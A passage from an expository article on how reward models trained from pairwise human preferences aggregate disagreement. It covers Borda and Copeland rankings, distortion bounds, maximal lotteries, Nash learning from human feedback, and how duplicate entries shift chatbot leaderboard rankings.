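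The negative weight arises because Y and Z have the same 60 per cent majority over W and X, although Z is twice as long as Y. The fit can narrow the gap between Y and Z only by rewarding Y's inaccuracy. The comparison between Y and Z has the opposite effect, but it is one pair against four. The unanimous comparison, between W and X, has little influence because the two differ only slightly.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can overrule a unanimous preference under a wide class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas many developers train the features as well. Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer formulas. Both results prove that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often they happen in large reward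 models.

### How much average utility the scale can lose

A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the same model of errors as Alipour and Goyal, in which b is larger for more accurate annotators. If each annotator makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below (b/2)(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)), which is about 2.5 for b = 5.

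The proof uses an example in which a minority value one response at 1 and the others at 0. The majority value that response at 0 and each of the others at a small positive amount. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a tie, so no method can pick out that response. But its average utility is 2.5 times as high as the others'. The comparisons don't reflect this difference because the minority's choices understate how much they care.

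Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of that minimum, or 6.4 for b = 5. Alipour and Goyal lower this bound to 5.1 for voters who rank every item. When b is large, the Borda count's distortion is at least about b, which is twice the minimum.

These figures leave out the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. Gölz and colleagues find that with the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b. In their example, one response appears in almost all the comparisons, so the rewards of two others depend almost entirely on how often each beats it. The original chatbot rarely produces the common response, and the penalty prevents training from making it much more likely. That leaves the other two, and training favors the one with far lower average utility.

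*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traced this result to the mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the original chatbot produces. When the two match, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion within a constant factor of the minimum any method can achieve. Developers can therefore avoid the exponential loss by comparing responses from the chatbot they are about to train, though some loss remains.

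### Methods that keep more than one scale

A *maximal lottery* uses the pairwise margins directly. It assigns each response a probability of being chosen, so that a response drawn from it has an expected margin of at least zero against one drawn from any other lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so in the five-voter profile it chooses A with probability 1.

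If one of the three annotators who rank A≻B≻C switches to C≻A≻B, A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 0.6, and B and C 0.2 each. The lottery's expected margin against A is 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0, and its expected margins against B and C are also zero. The Borda count still picks B, with 6 points to A's 5 and C's 4.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to training. The goal is a chatbot whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other chatbot, rather than one that maximizes a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion equals the minimum, about 2.5 for b = 5, regardless of which pairs the developers sample or how strong the penalty is. Exact duplicates also don't affect a maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that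 near-duplicates can change it, no matter how similar they are.

But a maximal lottery doesn't always preserve disagreement. It mixes responses when majorities form a cycle, but if one response beats each of the others by even a bare majority, the lottery always picks that response. With the original five annotators, it always picks A, even though two of them rank A last.

Another approach is to fit several scales. A mean and a spread for each response can show that people disagree about two responses, but not whether the people who like one also like the other. Averaging the columns of the score table to get β loses the same information about individual voters. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover it without knowing who made each choice. They start with many candidate reward functions and go through the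 comparisons in random order, discarding the candidates that get each comparison wrong unless all of them do. They repeat this with new random orders and slightly altered candidates to produce a set of reward functions, which should include one for each group.

### The theorem and practice

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair and a score for each response that can be set independently. Real annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the network has to generalize to new responses, prompts and people. Many developers also replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks by Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count. In the five-voter profile, this puts A first with two victories. The theorem therefore describes well how Bradley–Terry fitting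 treats disagreement that stays in the data, but a given reward model may not follow the Borda order.

Public rankings of chatbots come closer to the theorem's conditions. On the website LMArena, users compare responses from two anonymous chatbots, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives each chatbot its own separately fitted score. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, analysed about 100,000 of these votes and found that including or leaving out one family of related models moved other models by one to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random explained some but not all of these shifts. The Borda count also depends on which items are included.

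*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) finds a larger effect of duplicates in simulations based on the same site. When developers got credit for their best-placed entry, a single clone moved some models up by seven or more places. These simulations assumed the Bradley–Terry model was correct, so the gain probably came from the second entry's extra chance at a lucky score. The gains were larger where each pair had fewer votes.

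*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies the choices language models make when they answer the same questions repeatedly. The pooled choices can form cycles, but a mixture of Bradley–Terry models recovers several consistent orders from them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models with a mean and a spread, using public data in which several annotators judged each pair.

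A direct test of the theorem would need many annotators to compare the same responses, with each annotator's choices recorded. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that such data are scarce. Among existing data sets, PRISM has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores. MultiPref has four judgements on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. Four judgements can show that people disagree about a pair, but they give only a rough estimate of the vote share that the theorem assumes is known.
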